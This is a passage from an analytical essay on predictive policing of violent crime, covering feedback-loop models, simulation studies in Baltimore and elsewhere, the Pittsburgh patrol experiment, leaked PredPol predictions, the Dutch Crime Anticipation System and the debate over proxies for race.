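*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) describes a year-long experiment in Pittsburgh in which police chose half of their target cells by a simple 12-month average of serious violent crime. The same cells kept coming up, so these chronic hot spots covered only 1.8 percent of the city over the whole year. A feedback loop could produce such a stable list, but so could violence that really does stay in the same places. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to find out what happens to the records when patrols move while the pattern of crime stays the same.

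Loops also differ in direction. A reinforcing loop pushes a system further the way it is already going, while a balancing loop pulls it back. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) applies these engineering terms to machine learning. The fear about predictive policing is that a reinforcing loop will become "runaway". *Bias in algorithms* (European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2022) uses that word for a winner-takes-all outcome in which police keep going to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. A loop can also reduce bias. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations of online recommendations, a loop removed an initial bias because each decision brought in accurate new information about the group that the system had underestimated.

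### Two areas and one officer

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, by Ensign, Friedler and co-authors, gives the standard mathematical account of the runaway loop. The model has two areas, A and B, and one officer who visits one of them each day. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the area it represents. If the officer discovers an incident, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The chance of a patrol in A therefore always equals A's share of the recorded incidents.

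In the first version of the model, residents report no crimes, so incidents are recorded only when the officer is there to discover them. The officer is unbiased and discovers incidents in each area at a rate that matches the true crime rate, which means any distortion must come from the feedback loop.

Suppose the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, and the officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering an incident on a visit to either area. Crime is equal, so an allocation in proportion to crime would be half and half. But the chance that a given day adds a red ball is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent, and the chance that it adds a black one is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percent. Of the balls that go in, 60 percent will on average be red, which is exactly the share of red balls already there. The expected share of red after the next addition is

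0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

A seems to have more crime according to the records, but it has 60 percent of the new records only because it had 60 percent of the visits.

The actual share moves up and down by chance, with no tendency towards 50 percent. Each new ball changes it less than the one before, because the urn keeps filling. The share eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 100 percent whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. For 60 and 40 balls, the distribution is centred on 60 percent, and the share has about a 95 percent chance of settling between 50 and 69 percent.

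The fewer records there are at the start, the more the outcome depends on chance. With six red balls and four black ones, the average outcome is still 60 percent, but the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points instead of 5, and B has roughly a one in four chance of ending up with most of the patrols. If the officer had tossed a fair coin each morning instead, each area's share of the records would have approached half in the long run.

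### When one area has slightly more crime

Now let the officer's chance of discovering an incident be 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. In proportion to crime, B should get 52.4 percent of patrols. If a and b are the current shares of A and B in the urn, then

B's share of new records = 0.11b / (0.10a + 0.11b)

With a at 60 percent and b at 40 percent, this comes to 42.3 percent, slightly more than B's current 40 percent. The formula gives a figure higher than b at every split except when b is 0 or 100 percent, so B's share tends to rise, even past 52.4 percent. The balance at 0 percent is unstable, because B's share tends to grow as long as the urn holds any black balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols, however small the difference in crime.

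The proof does not establish how long this takes, and when differences are small it can take a very long time. If the urn grows smoothly at its average rate, B does not draw level with A until the urn holds about 6,900 balls. At one visit a day, that takes about 180 years. A department with hundreds of officers would accumulate records much faster. A model that drops old records also changes faster, because new records then make up more of the total.

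Ensign and colleagues included such forgetting when they simulated patrols in Oakland, giving every ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. They based their crime rates on Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use. The area with the most police records started with 609 balls and had an estimated 3.69 incidents a day, and the area with the second most started with 379 balls and had 2.82. Allocating patrols in proportion to these rates would have sent 56.7 percent of them to the first area. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 simulated days each, the model converged on sending the officer only to that area.

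### Correcting the records

The loop arises because an area's chance of adding a record depends on its share of patrols as well as on its crime. The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose is to throw some discovered incidents away. Whenever the officer discovers an incident, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. The expected number of records kept per day is then

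A: a × λ_A × b

B: b × λ_B × a

where λ_A and λ_B (lambda) are the discovery rates. The factor a × b appears in both lines and cancels out when one compares them. With shares of 60 and 40 percent and rates of 10 and 11 percent, A gains 0.0240 records a day and B gains 0.0264. B's share of the new records is 52.4 percent, and it would be the same if the current split were 90 to 10. If B has less than that share of the urn, the new records raise it, and if B has more, they lower it. The patrols therefore settle in proportion to crime.

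Discarding records would waste much of the data. If patrols were split 90 to 10, the department would throw out nine in ten of the incidents discovered in the heavily patrolled area. It could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from areas that were more likely to be patrolled. Survey statisticians use the same method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some households were more likely than others to be sampled.

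The correction changes the data without altering the forecasting software, so a department could apply it to a commercial product. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's published algorithm, using 180 days of records and 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the correction, the split of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not approach the right ratio. The corrected split was still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

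This correction would be harder to apply to real patrols. It requires every area to have some chance of a visit, but software that lists only the twenty highest-scoring cells gives most of the city none. Weighting the records cannot recover incidents that officers were not there to discover. The correction also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere. If they search more people in A, or if more of A's crime happens in the open, the records will still overstate crime in A. In FRA simulations that left out residents' reports, all the patrols could end up in the area with less crime because its crime was easier to see.

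### How calls from residents weaken the loop

Residents can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. In the urn, their calls add black balls even on days when the officer is in A, which prevents either colour from taking over completely. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight w and reported ones a weight 1 − w, and assume that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas. The expected additions per day become

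A: λ_A × (w × a + 1 − w)

B: λ_B × (w × b + 1 − w)

The split stops moving when A's share of these additions equals its share of the urn. To see how much reports help, suppose that B has twice as much crime as A, with rates of 20 and 10 percent, so that it should get 66.7 percent of patrols. Solving the equations for different weights gives these long-run splits:

| Share of records that officers discovered | B's share of patrols |
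|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 85% | 91% |
| 37% | 73% |
| 5% | 67.3% |
| 0% | 66.7% |

As long as officers discover any of the incidents, B gets more than its proportionate share of patrols, so reports weaken the loop but do not remove it, as Ensign and colleagues conclude. The error shrinks quickly as the share of incidents discovered by officers falls. When officers discover 5 percent of recorded incidents, the loop moves less than one patrol in a hundred to the wrong place. In England and Wales, officers discover about 4.5 percent of recorded crimes with a victim. Records of drug possession belong near the top of the table.

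These figures depend on residents in both areas being equally willing to call. FRA found that when crime was nearly equal but reporting rates differed by more than a factor of two, the area with less crime could get most of the patrols. In that case, the calls are the main source of error.

### Three forecasting methods in Baltimore

A model with two areas and one officer leaves out most of what happens in a city. Semsar and colleagues simulated patrols in Baltimore, where police began using predictive models around 2018. They wanted to see whether feedback loops would appear with real crime patterns and whether older methods would avoid them, so they compared PredPol with the one-month and one-year KDE hot spot maps described earlier.

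The researchers treated 207,447 police records as a complete list of crimes and simulated 300 days of patrols starting on 1 January 2019. Each day, the simulation assigned officers to neighbourhoods based on the forecast. Every officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so on average one officer would detect half of the crimes there, two would detect 75 percent and three about 88 percent. Crimes that nobody detected or reported were left out of the model's data. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all offences or aggravated assault only) and the source of the records (detected crimes alone, or detected crimes plus a random 40 percent of all crimes to represent calls from the public). They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times.

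On average PredPol performed best. It detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings, and in six it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in patrols relative to crime. Its advantage did not last, however. On the final day, the one-year KDE map detected the most crime in six of the eight settings. The trends over the 300 days show why:

| Number of settings, out of eight, in which | PredPol | One-month KDE | One-year KDE |
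|---|---|---|---|
| patrols became less proportionate to crime across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| the racial gap in patrols relative to crime widened | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| the racial gap in average share of patrols widened | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| the share of crime detected fell | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three methods produced feedback loops, so going back to ordinary hot spot maps would not avoid the problem. PredPol was the fairest of the three, but its bias usually grew fastest, so it might have lost that lead in a longer simulation. The one-year map probably changed slowly because a few weeks of skewed records are a small part of the data it averages.

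The direction of the drift depended on which crimes were in the data. When the data included all offences, PredPol's patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and the places it most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton. When the data included only aggravated assault, the patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. Of the ten neighbourhoods that the methods most often over-policed in the assault settings, all but Downtown were Black. The Baltimore results therefore do not contradict the usual concern about race in forecasts of violence.

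In some settings the racial gap narrowed. Semsar and colleagues found that in all of these cases, patrols were moving towards the group that had fewer at the start. The gap was closing before reopening in the other direction, and 300 days may have been too short to see it reopen. They also found that bias could ease for a while when the pattern of reported crime shifted, whereas in the urn model it grows steadily.

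The size of these effects is weak evidence of what would happen in a real department. A 50 percent chance of detection per officer is far higher than anything in police statistics, and the single reporting rate of 40 percent is too low for aggravated assault. Both choices make the loop stronger. The simulated patrols also deterred no crime, a limitation that Semsar and colleagues acknowledge. None of the eight settings gave the models a record of every crime regardless of patrols. Without that comparison, the effect of the loop is difficult to separate from ordinary seasonal changes in where crime occurs.

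### Model, data or too few patrols

Researchers disagree about what causes the loop. *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to the choice of model. PredPol's formula assumes that crimes trigger further crimes nearby. To test the formula where that assumption was false, Chapman and colleagues scattered artificial crimes completely at random over a grid of 1,600 cells.

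In the simulation, all cells were equally dangerous, and police recorded about 30 percent of crimes in each as a baseline. To represent extra officers, the chance of recording a crime rose above the baseline in cells where PredPol predicted more crime. The new records went back into the model each day. A feedback loop was visible by day 10, and by day 48 the cells had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one. Cells that happened to have a few more crimes early on attracted patrols, and the additional records kept the patrols there.

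In a further test with a higher baseline, to which patrols added little, the cells did not separate. When Chapman and colleagues removed police recording from the simulation altogether, PredPol correctly treated the random crimes as background and no hot spots formed. They conclude from this that the loop starts when police are dispatched.

Semsar and colleagues argue that this undermines the claim about the model, since the second test changed the data but not the model. They also suggest that scarce patrols could produce the hot spots. If police can visit only ten areas, they write, those ten will stand out in the records even if the model ranks every area equally. This point is sound in general but does not fit the simulation Chapman and colleagues describe, in which recording rises gradually with the predicted rate across the whole grid, with no ten-area limit.

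In their Bogotá study, Akpinar and colleagues found the same errors with two different models and attributed them to the data. However, patrols did not change the crime records in their simulation, so the study examined bias already in the data and cannot settle what drives a feedback loop.

The urn shows that counting past incidents is enough to create a feedback loop, but the choice of model affects how the loop develops. FRA simulated two districts with equal crime, no reports from residents and an initial patrol split of 80 to 20. When police were sent out in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 80 to 20 indefinitely. When a naive Bayes classifier, a basic machine-learning method, chose where to send them, one district had all the patrols after about 40 weeks. Even when patrols started evenly split, the classifier eventually sent them all to one district because it amplified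 random noise. In ten runs, it picked each district five times, after between 75 and more than 400 weeks.

These results suggest that the loop exists because patrols affect the records, and that the model and the number of patrols determine how much damage it does. A department could therefore weaken the loop without replacing its software, for example by removing incidents that patrols discovered from the training data. Replacing PredPol with another model trained on those incidents would leave the cause in place.

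All of these simulations used conditions that favour a loop. FRA assumed that a police visit makes detection five times as likely, and one of the runs by Chapman and colleagues had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every cell. When they used more realistic numbers, based on police data, the loop was weaker and the results were inconclusive. (The paper calls these data "Kent-like", but they come from Hackney, which is a London borough.)

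### Does the argument hold for violent crime?

Forecasts of violent crime can enter a runaway feedback loop only if patrols follow the forecasts and officers on patrol record violence that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Those records must also enter the model, and the patrols must not prevent more violence than they add to the records.

Patrols seem to follow the forecasts, at least when a department makes an effort. In the Pittsburgh experiment, cells on the list had 12.9 extra patrols a week, compared with 1.9 in similar cells that the researchers kept off it. Even so, officers spent an average of 35.5 minutes a day in each cell instead of the planned 45. Simulations usually assume that officers follow the forecasts exactly, which makes the simulated feedback loop somewhat stronger than it would be in practice.

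The argument is weakest on whether patrols add records of violence. Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose to forecast homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault because reports of these offences depend less on whether police are nearby. But officers can affect the records without witnessing a crime. A victim may be more willing to speak to an officer who is already on the street, or less willing if the neighbourhood resents the patrols. Semsar and colleagues point out that officers may be more vigilant when they know they are in a high-risk area. An officer who expects serious violence may also record a fight as an aggravated assault rather than a simple assault. Nobody has measured how large these effects are.

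Companies that sell forecasts say they leave out arrests, drug crimes or minor offences. PredPol's developers have also denied that sending police to a predicted location inflates its crime figures. Leaving out drug and nuisance offences removes the records that depend most on patrols. Leaving out arrests doesn't remove every crime that patrols discover, because an officer who comes across a robbery files a crime report even if no one is arrested, and that report stays in the data. Only a model trained solely on calls from the public would exclude it. Such a model would still be affected by differences in people's willingness to call, as *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cautions.

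A model's inputs can also reintroduce the feedback loop. One of the two Pittsburgh models predicted serious violence partly from counts of other crimes and emergency calls. If any of those counts rise when officers are around, patrols can raise the forecast for violence without adding any violent crimes to the records. To prevent this, a department has to check every input as well as the label.

The last condition concerns deterrence, which most of the simulations leave out. An example with two areas shows how much it matters. Each area has 100 assaults a year, residents report 60 of them, and the single patrol goes to whichever area had more records the year before. If officers on patrol discover 3 of the 40 unreported assaults, the patrolled area has 63 records and the other has 60, so the patrol stays there every year, although the areas are equally violent. The patrol would move only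 if the second area had more than 105 assaults. The loop is real but limited, because a moderate difference in actual violence would break it.

If the patrol also prevents a quarter of the assaults, the patrolled area has 75, of which residents report 45 and officers discover about 2. Its 47 records are well below the other area's 60. Deterrence therefore turns the reinforcing loop into a balancing one, in which the patrol moves to the other area the next year and back the year after.

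A balancing loop also causes errors. If a patrol cuts assaults in the first area from 120 to 90, and recorded assaults to about 57, the second area looks worse with its 60 records. The patrol then leaves, and assaults in the first area return to 120. The more violent area looked safer because the patrol was working. To avoid this error, analysts would have to estimate how many crimes the patrols prevented and add them back before making the next forecast.

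Patrols may also move crime instead of preventing it. *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors* (2025), a statistical paper on crime patterns, reviews conflicting evidence. Several analyses found that crime also fell on nearby streets, but research from 2017 found that increases within 250 metres more than cancelled out the reduction, mainly for property crime. If violence moved similarly, the forecast would rise in neighbouring cells and patrols would keep following the violence from block to block.

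### Evidence from real patrols

The Pittsburgh experiment is the best available evidence on the link between patrols and records of violence. Fitzpatrick and colleagues divided each of the city's six police zones in half. Every week the models picked the highest-risk cells in both halves, but police received the list for only one half, and the halves swapped the following week. Over the year, the patrolled cells had 25.3 percent fewer serious violent crimes than the unpatrolled ones, about 71 compared with 95.

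These are recorded crimes, so the difference combines the violence that patrols prevented with any violence they added to the records. The patrolled cells had fewer records than the others, but they should have had more if the runaway argument applied here. The patrols also produced little enforcement. Officers made four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each, two for minor drug offences and two after calls about domestic disturbances.

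This evidence comes from one city, and a difference of 24 crimes is small. Pittsburgh's officers were told to talk to residents and avoid aggressive enforcement. A department that used its forecasts to decide where to stop and search people might generate very different records. The study's design also prevented any feedback loop from building up, because no cell could be on the police list two weeks in a row.

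The other often-cited trial took place in Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared arrests on days when PredPol's algorithm chose the patrol areas with arrests on days when a human analyst did, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of those arrested. Chapman and colleagues object that the trial covered only burglary and car crime. It also compared the algorithm with analysts from the same department, whose choices could have carried the same bias. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not measure where patrols concentrate after long use, which is where a feedback loop would show up.

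Studies of the forecasts alone cannot show whether a feedback loop is operating. The news organisation The Markup found that PredPol's predictions in American cities were often many times higher in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. A loop could produce that pattern, but so could old biases in the records or real differences in crime. Distinguishing between these causes would require several years of data from a working system, with each record showing whether a resident reported the incident or an officer discovered it, and none of these studies had such data.

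## Neighbourhood as a proxy for race and income

PredPol's software based its predictions on the type, location, and date and time of past crimes. The company argued that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", as quoted in The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). But where people of different races live in different places, location carries much of the same information as race.

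Statisticians call a variable a proxy when it carries information about a characteristic that the model is not given. Location is a proxy for race, which is a protected characteristic. It is also a proxy for income, because housing costs limit where people can afford to live.

### Guessing race from a cell

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, 70,000 are white and 30,000 are Black. Someone guessing a resident's race with no other information does best by always answering "white", which is right 70 percent of the time. If every cell were 30 percent Black, knowing the resident's cell would not improve the guess. But suppose housing is segregated, so that the northern cells have 25,000 residents, 90 percent of them Black, and the remaining cells have 75,000 residents, 10 percent of them Black. Guessing "Black" in the northern cells and "white" elsewhere is then right for 22,500 + 67,500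 people, or 90 percent of the city.

If the northern cells have more recorded crime, a forecasting model ranks them higher and police send patrols there. The model does not need to infer residents' race to do this. Those cells are home to 75 percent of the city's Black residents and less than 4 percent of its white residents.

A place-based forecast cannot drop the proxy as well, because it has to predict crime for particular locations. A bank, by contrast, can drop postcodes from a credit model and still score its applicants.

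### Why a location predicts recorded violence

Suppose police record twice as many assaults in a city's mostly Black cells as in its mostly white ones, and the forecast reflects this. At least three different situations could explain the difference.

A mostly Black district may have more violence for reasons that have nothing to do with race. Perhaps it has a stadium and late-night bars, and visitors get into fights there on Saturday nights. If the bars moved to another district, the fights would happen there instead.

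Disadvantage may instead explain the racial pattern in the forecast. Poverty, unemployment and empty buildings may increase violence, and Black neighbourhoods may have more of all three after decades of segregation and underinvestment. If so, the violence is real, and the pattern appears because disadvantage is correlated with race.

The figure may instead reflect only police attention. Violence could be equally common everywhere, with more of it recorded in Black neighbourhoods because officers have spent more time there. The forecast would then follow past police presence. The drug records from Oakland come closest to this situation.

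An analyst can tell these explanations apart with two comparisons. The first compares police records with a count of violence that does not depend on the police, such as assaults treated in hospital, mapped by where the attack happened. The second compares mostly Black cells with mostly white cells that are similar in other ways, such as nightlife or poverty. For each explanation, the invented figures below show how many times higher the count would be in mostly Black cells if that explanation alone accounted for the whole gap.

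| Comparison | Nightlife | Disadvantage | Police attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police records, all cells | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hospital-treated assaults, all cells | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hospital-treated assaults, cells with similar nightlife | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hospital-treated assaults, equally poor cells | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In real cities, the gap in police records will reflect both real differences in violence and differences in how it is recorded. If police records were twice as high in mostly Black cells as in other cells, and hospital counts were 1.5 times as high, the police records would overstate the ratio by a third. Part of that excess could arise because residents of those cells are more willing to call the police, so the analyst would also have to separate incidents reported by residents from those discovered by officers.

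The test has practical limits too. Few cells have enough hospital-treated assaults to compare individually, so the analyst has to pool many cells over several years. A heavily segregated city may have no mostly white cells as poor as its poorest Black ones, so those cannot be matched. Cells with the same average income can also differ in wealth, schools or housing, so a gap that remains after matching probably reflects disadvantage the analyst did not measure.

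### The leaked PredPol predictions

The largest study of who lives where PredPol predicted crime used files that the company had left unprotected online. Reporters from Gizmodo and The Markup reached the files through a link on the Los Angeles police website and downloaded them in 2020 and again in January 2021. Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021) describes data from 70 jurisdictions and customers. The reporters kept only American police agencies with at least six months of data and removed predictions from outside the dates when each agency used the software. That left 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies, made between February 2018 and January 2021.

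The Markup (2021) matched each prediction to a census block group, the smallest area with recent figures on race and income, averaging about 1,600 residents. In each jurisdiction, the reporters compared residents of the 5 percent of block groups with the most predictions with those of the jurisdiction as a whole. They also calculated a rank correlation between predictions and each demographic group's presence, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

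| Group | Jurisdictions, out of 38, where the group's share was higher in the most-targeted areas than overall | Median correlation with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 0.16 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 0.14 |
| Asian residents | 13 | −0.07 |
| White residents | 8 | −0.26 |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 | 0.27 |
| Households earning over $200,000 | 8 | −0.21 |

In 28 jurisdictions, the areas with the fewest predictions had a larger share of white residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. Some local differences were large. In Salisbury, Maryland, the median block group was about 26 percent Black, but the most-targeted block groups were about 51 percent Black.

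The correlations are weak, and many heavily targeted areas did not fit the pattern. The figures for whole block groups may also understate the pattern, because PredPol's squares are much smaller. The Markup checked individual blocks using older census data for 135 block groups whose populations had changed little. In 36 of the 46 mostly white block groups among them, the predictions fell most often on blocks with a higher share of Black or Latino residents. In one mostly white part of Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block whose residents were almost all Latino. Small squares, which police value for their precision, can therefore make location a closer proxy for race.

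Many predictions also fell on public housing. At the Sweet Union Apartments in Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol forecast assaults about five times a day, or 3,276 times in 614 days. Officers made 31 arrests there over the same period, four of them for assault or domestic violence. This large gap does not prove the forecasts wrong, because many assaults never lead to an arrest. PredPol said that Jacksonville had caused repeat predictions by setting up too many shifts.

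Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". One complaint was that the files for at least 20 departments included predictions generated after those departments had stopped using the software, but the reporters had already removed those predictions. On the disparities, he said the software had no demographic information and made more predictions in areas where residents reported more crime.

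The Markup answered that some victims report crime less often than others. In a federal survey, people earning $50,000 or more a year reported crimes 12 percent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. By itself, that difference would make a poor area look about 14 percent more dangerous than an equally violent rich one. That seems far too small to explain the figures from Elgin, Illinois. Over 29 months, the software made 2,900 predictions there at Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex, and 154 in a mostly white area about four miles away.

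However, prediction counts exaggerate differences in risk, because a cell just above the cutoff every day collects hundreds of predictions a year while a cell just below it collects none. Elgin's deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler, called the result "policing bias-by-proxy". He said the algorithm used both emergency calls from Buena Vista and the incidents behind arrests there. Police also spent a lot of time at the complex because of other programmes. The count of 2,900 therefore reflects both residents' need for help and past police attention, and nobody has separated the two.

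### Population is the wrong yardstick for accuracy

The analysis is limited mainly because it compares predictions with population, and The Markup acknowledges that it could not check whether the predicted crimes took place. Suppose a mostly Black district has 30 percent of a city's residents and receives 60 percent of the predictions. If 60 percent of the city's assaults happen there, the predictions match the violence. If only 30 percent do, the software has predicted twice the district's actual share. The comparison with population is the same in either case. The Markup's figures are therefore strong evidence of who lives in the targeted areas, but not of why the software targeted those areas.

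In all 11 departments that supplied detailed records, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per head than the jurisdiction overall. Disadvantage and police attention would each produce that result, so the arrest data do not settle the question either.

The analysis also does not isolate violent crime, because nearly every agency combined different offences in a single prediction. Grass Valley, California, for example, mixed assaults and weapons crimes with commercial burglaries and car accidents. A neighbourhood could rank high in these predictions without much violence.

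Four of the 38 agencies used PredPol to forecast drug crimes, against the company's advice and despite the bias in drug-crime records. But two of the four, Boone County in Indiana and Piscataway in New Jersey, were among the ten jurisdictions that did not follow the usual trends in race and income, so drug forecasts probably do not explain the overall pattern. In Piscataway, many predictions concerned traffic offences on major roads. In Farmers Branch, Texas, another of the ten, many fell on car parks at shops and sports fields in wealthier, whiter areas. Those predictions reflect where cars are and have little to do with who lives nearby.

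It is also unclear how many predictions led to a patrol. Only the police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, provided more than a few days of data. Its officers responded to less than 2 percent of the predictions, although the records may be incomplete.

### The Dutch Crime Anticipation System

The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) initially used some characteristics of residents, which PredPol left out of its software. CAS began in Amsterdam in 2014 and expanded across the country from 2017. Its developer, Dick Willems, explains in the presentation *CAS* that the system divided Amsterdam into 125-metre squares and excluded empty land and water, which left about 11,500 squares. The inputs for each square included recent crimes, local businesses, the distance to the homes of known offenders, and demographic and socioeconomic figures from the national statistics office.

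A simplified version of the model gave an average square a 0.8 percent chance of a mugging in the next two weeks. If a mugging had happened there in the past eight months, the chance rose to 4.9 percent. Two or more violent incidents in the past half year raised it to 8.4 percent, and a large number of houses raised it to 10.2 percent. None of these steps used residents' income or origin, which suggests that the forecast depended mostly on crime history.

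The distance to known offenders is a less obvious problem. In the simplified burglary model, having ten known burglars at an average distance of under 400 metres raised the chance of a burglary from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. People become known to the police when officers suspect or catch them, so this input can bring past police attention into a forecast even if every crime report comes from the public.

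Sources disagree on whether CAS also used residents' migration background. VICE (2020) listed the "number of non-Western immigrants" among the variables the system had used, but DutchNews' *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings* (2017) reported that Willems had told a Dutch newspaper that the system left out ethnicity because it was a "politically incorrect variable".

Two members of parliament, Mutluer and Van Baarle, questioned the justice minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, about the system in 2022. In the June exchange, *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), the minister said that the published list of variables did not include origin or nationality. In the November exchange, *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), the minister disclosed that until recently the police had received the percentage of "non-Western" residents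 as part of a larger dataset. The minister said that the police had not used this figure as an input and had now blocked its delivery.

The category "non-Western" is closer to race than its name suggests. As van Schie explains in *The Datafication of Race Ethnicity*, Dutch statisticians counted people with roots in Japan and Indonesia as "Western" and people with roots in Turkey, Suriname or the rest of Asia as "non-Western". A Dutch citizen born in Amsterdam to a mother from Suriname was also counted as "non-Western".

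Even without this figure, CAS would still have had some of the same information. It kept using neighbourhood statistics on income, age, household type and socioeconomic status until 2022, according to *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* (Van Weel, 2026), a later justice minister's answers to parliament. If residents with a migration background are concentrated in poorer areas, those statistics partly indicate where they live. According to the November 2022 answers, excluding data on origin makes indirect discrimination less likely but cannot rule it out, because the crime reports themselves may be biased. That risk is greatest for vague complaints, such as nuisance by young people. At the time, 71 police teams used CAS to forecast such nuisance, compared with 56 that used it for street robbery.

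By the end, the system relied on past incidents and known suspects living nearby, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry, and the police began phasing it out on 1 December 2025. Van Weel said its practical benefit was unclear and that fixing its shortcomings would have cost more than it was worth. The minister accepted that the forecasts may have led to heavier policing in some neighbourhoods, but said the police had received no reports of actual discrimination. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because residents who saw more officers on their street could not have known that a forecast was the reason.

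The evidence against CAS is also limited. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that the system had not been checked for bias enough to conclude whether discrimination had occurred. *The Politics and Biases of the “Crime Anticipation System”* (2018), a paper from Utrecht University, argues from an analysis of the data categories that the system reproduced existing ideas about suspects, but does not measure whom the patrols affected. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of CAS forecasts with an independent count of crime in neighbourhoods with many migrants and in those with few.

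### Amnesty's survey of British forces

Amnesty International UK's 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of those in the UK, had used predictive tools. Of these, 32 had used geographic tools, which range from crime prediction to mapping and profiling of areas, and 11 had used tools that assess individuals. The figures cover past as well as current use and are based on freedom of information requests, public documents and interviews with residents and experts.

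Amnesty also argues that the tools are racist and breach human rights. Its main statistical evidence is stop-and-search rates. In the year to March 2023, police carried out 24.5 searches for every 1,000 Black people and 5.9 for every 1,000 white people, a ratio of about 4.2. Police in the London borough of Lambeth began using a form of risk terrain modelling in September 2020, and over the following winter and most of 2021 they searched Black people at more than four times the rate for white people. In the West Midlands, where police map the risk of knife crime, the ratio in 2024 was about 4.5.

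These figures are good evidence that police search Black people disproportionately, but weak evidence that forecasts caused the disparity. The ratios in Lambeth and the West Midlands are close to the national one, although the national ratio is an imperfect benchmark because so many forces have used these tools. A better test would compare the ratio before and after a force adopted forecasting, or searches inside and outside the flagged areas. Without such a comparison, Amnesty's claim that the technology is "supercharging racism" is unproven. It is plausible where a model learns from search records or where officers treat a flagged area as a reason to search people, but it has to be shown separately for each force.

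### When the forecast matches the shootings

Bias is hardest to judge when the violence is real and the victims are mostly Black. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 10,000 residents, with 20 shootings a year in the mostly Black one and 2 in the mostly white one. If hospital records match the police figures, police attention does not explain the gap. A forecast would rank the mostly Black neighbourhood far higher, and people disagree about whether that forecast is biased.

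Those who say the forecast is not biased define bias as systematic error for or against a group, and they find none here. They argue that a forecast rating the neighbourhoods as equal would hide most of the danger to Black residents, and that a commander who trusted it would send half the patrols to the neighbourhood with one in eleven of the shootings. If patrols prevented a tenth of shootings wherever they went, they would prevent two a year in the mostly Black neighbourhood and one every five years in the other. On this view, failing to protect Black victims is also a form of discrimination, and an accurate count of shootings makes that failure harder to ignore.

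Gizmodo reports that in 2018 PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have led police to patrol Latino residents two to four times as much as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They devised an adjustment that spread patrols more evenly but made the forecasts less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods".

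Critics who call the forecast biased object to its effect on residents who have shot no one, though they accept the count of shootings. Even if each of the 20 shootings had two attackers, all of them different residents, that would be 40 people out of 10,000. The other 99.6 percent live with the same patrols and the same chance of being stopped because of their address, while a white resident across town who behaves the same way does not. Since address is correlated with race, the burden falls much as it would under a rule that used race openly.

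Critics also object that the forecast does not consider what caused the violence. If segregation and underinvestment helped to produce the shootings, their effects become a reason for more policing, presented as a neutral number. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal writes that critical race scholars showed how "colourblind" law could hide structural inequality, and that the supposed objectivity of algorithms can do the same. A city could use the same map to decide where to put street lighting, youth workers or medical help, but PredPol sold it as a list of places to patrol. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Markup that communities with troubled relationships with the police "need resources to fill basic social needs" instead.

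The first group is right that this forecast is an unbiased estimate of where people will be shot, and that "correcting" it would make Black victims less visible. But an accurate estimate does not justify the patrols that follow from it, which are defensible only if they prevent enough shootings to outweigh the burden they place on residents who have done nothing wrong. The defence also applies only to forecasts of shootings. A department whose list combines assaults, drug offences and complaints about teenagers cannot justify that list by pointing to the number of people shot.

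## How accurate a forecast of violent crime can be

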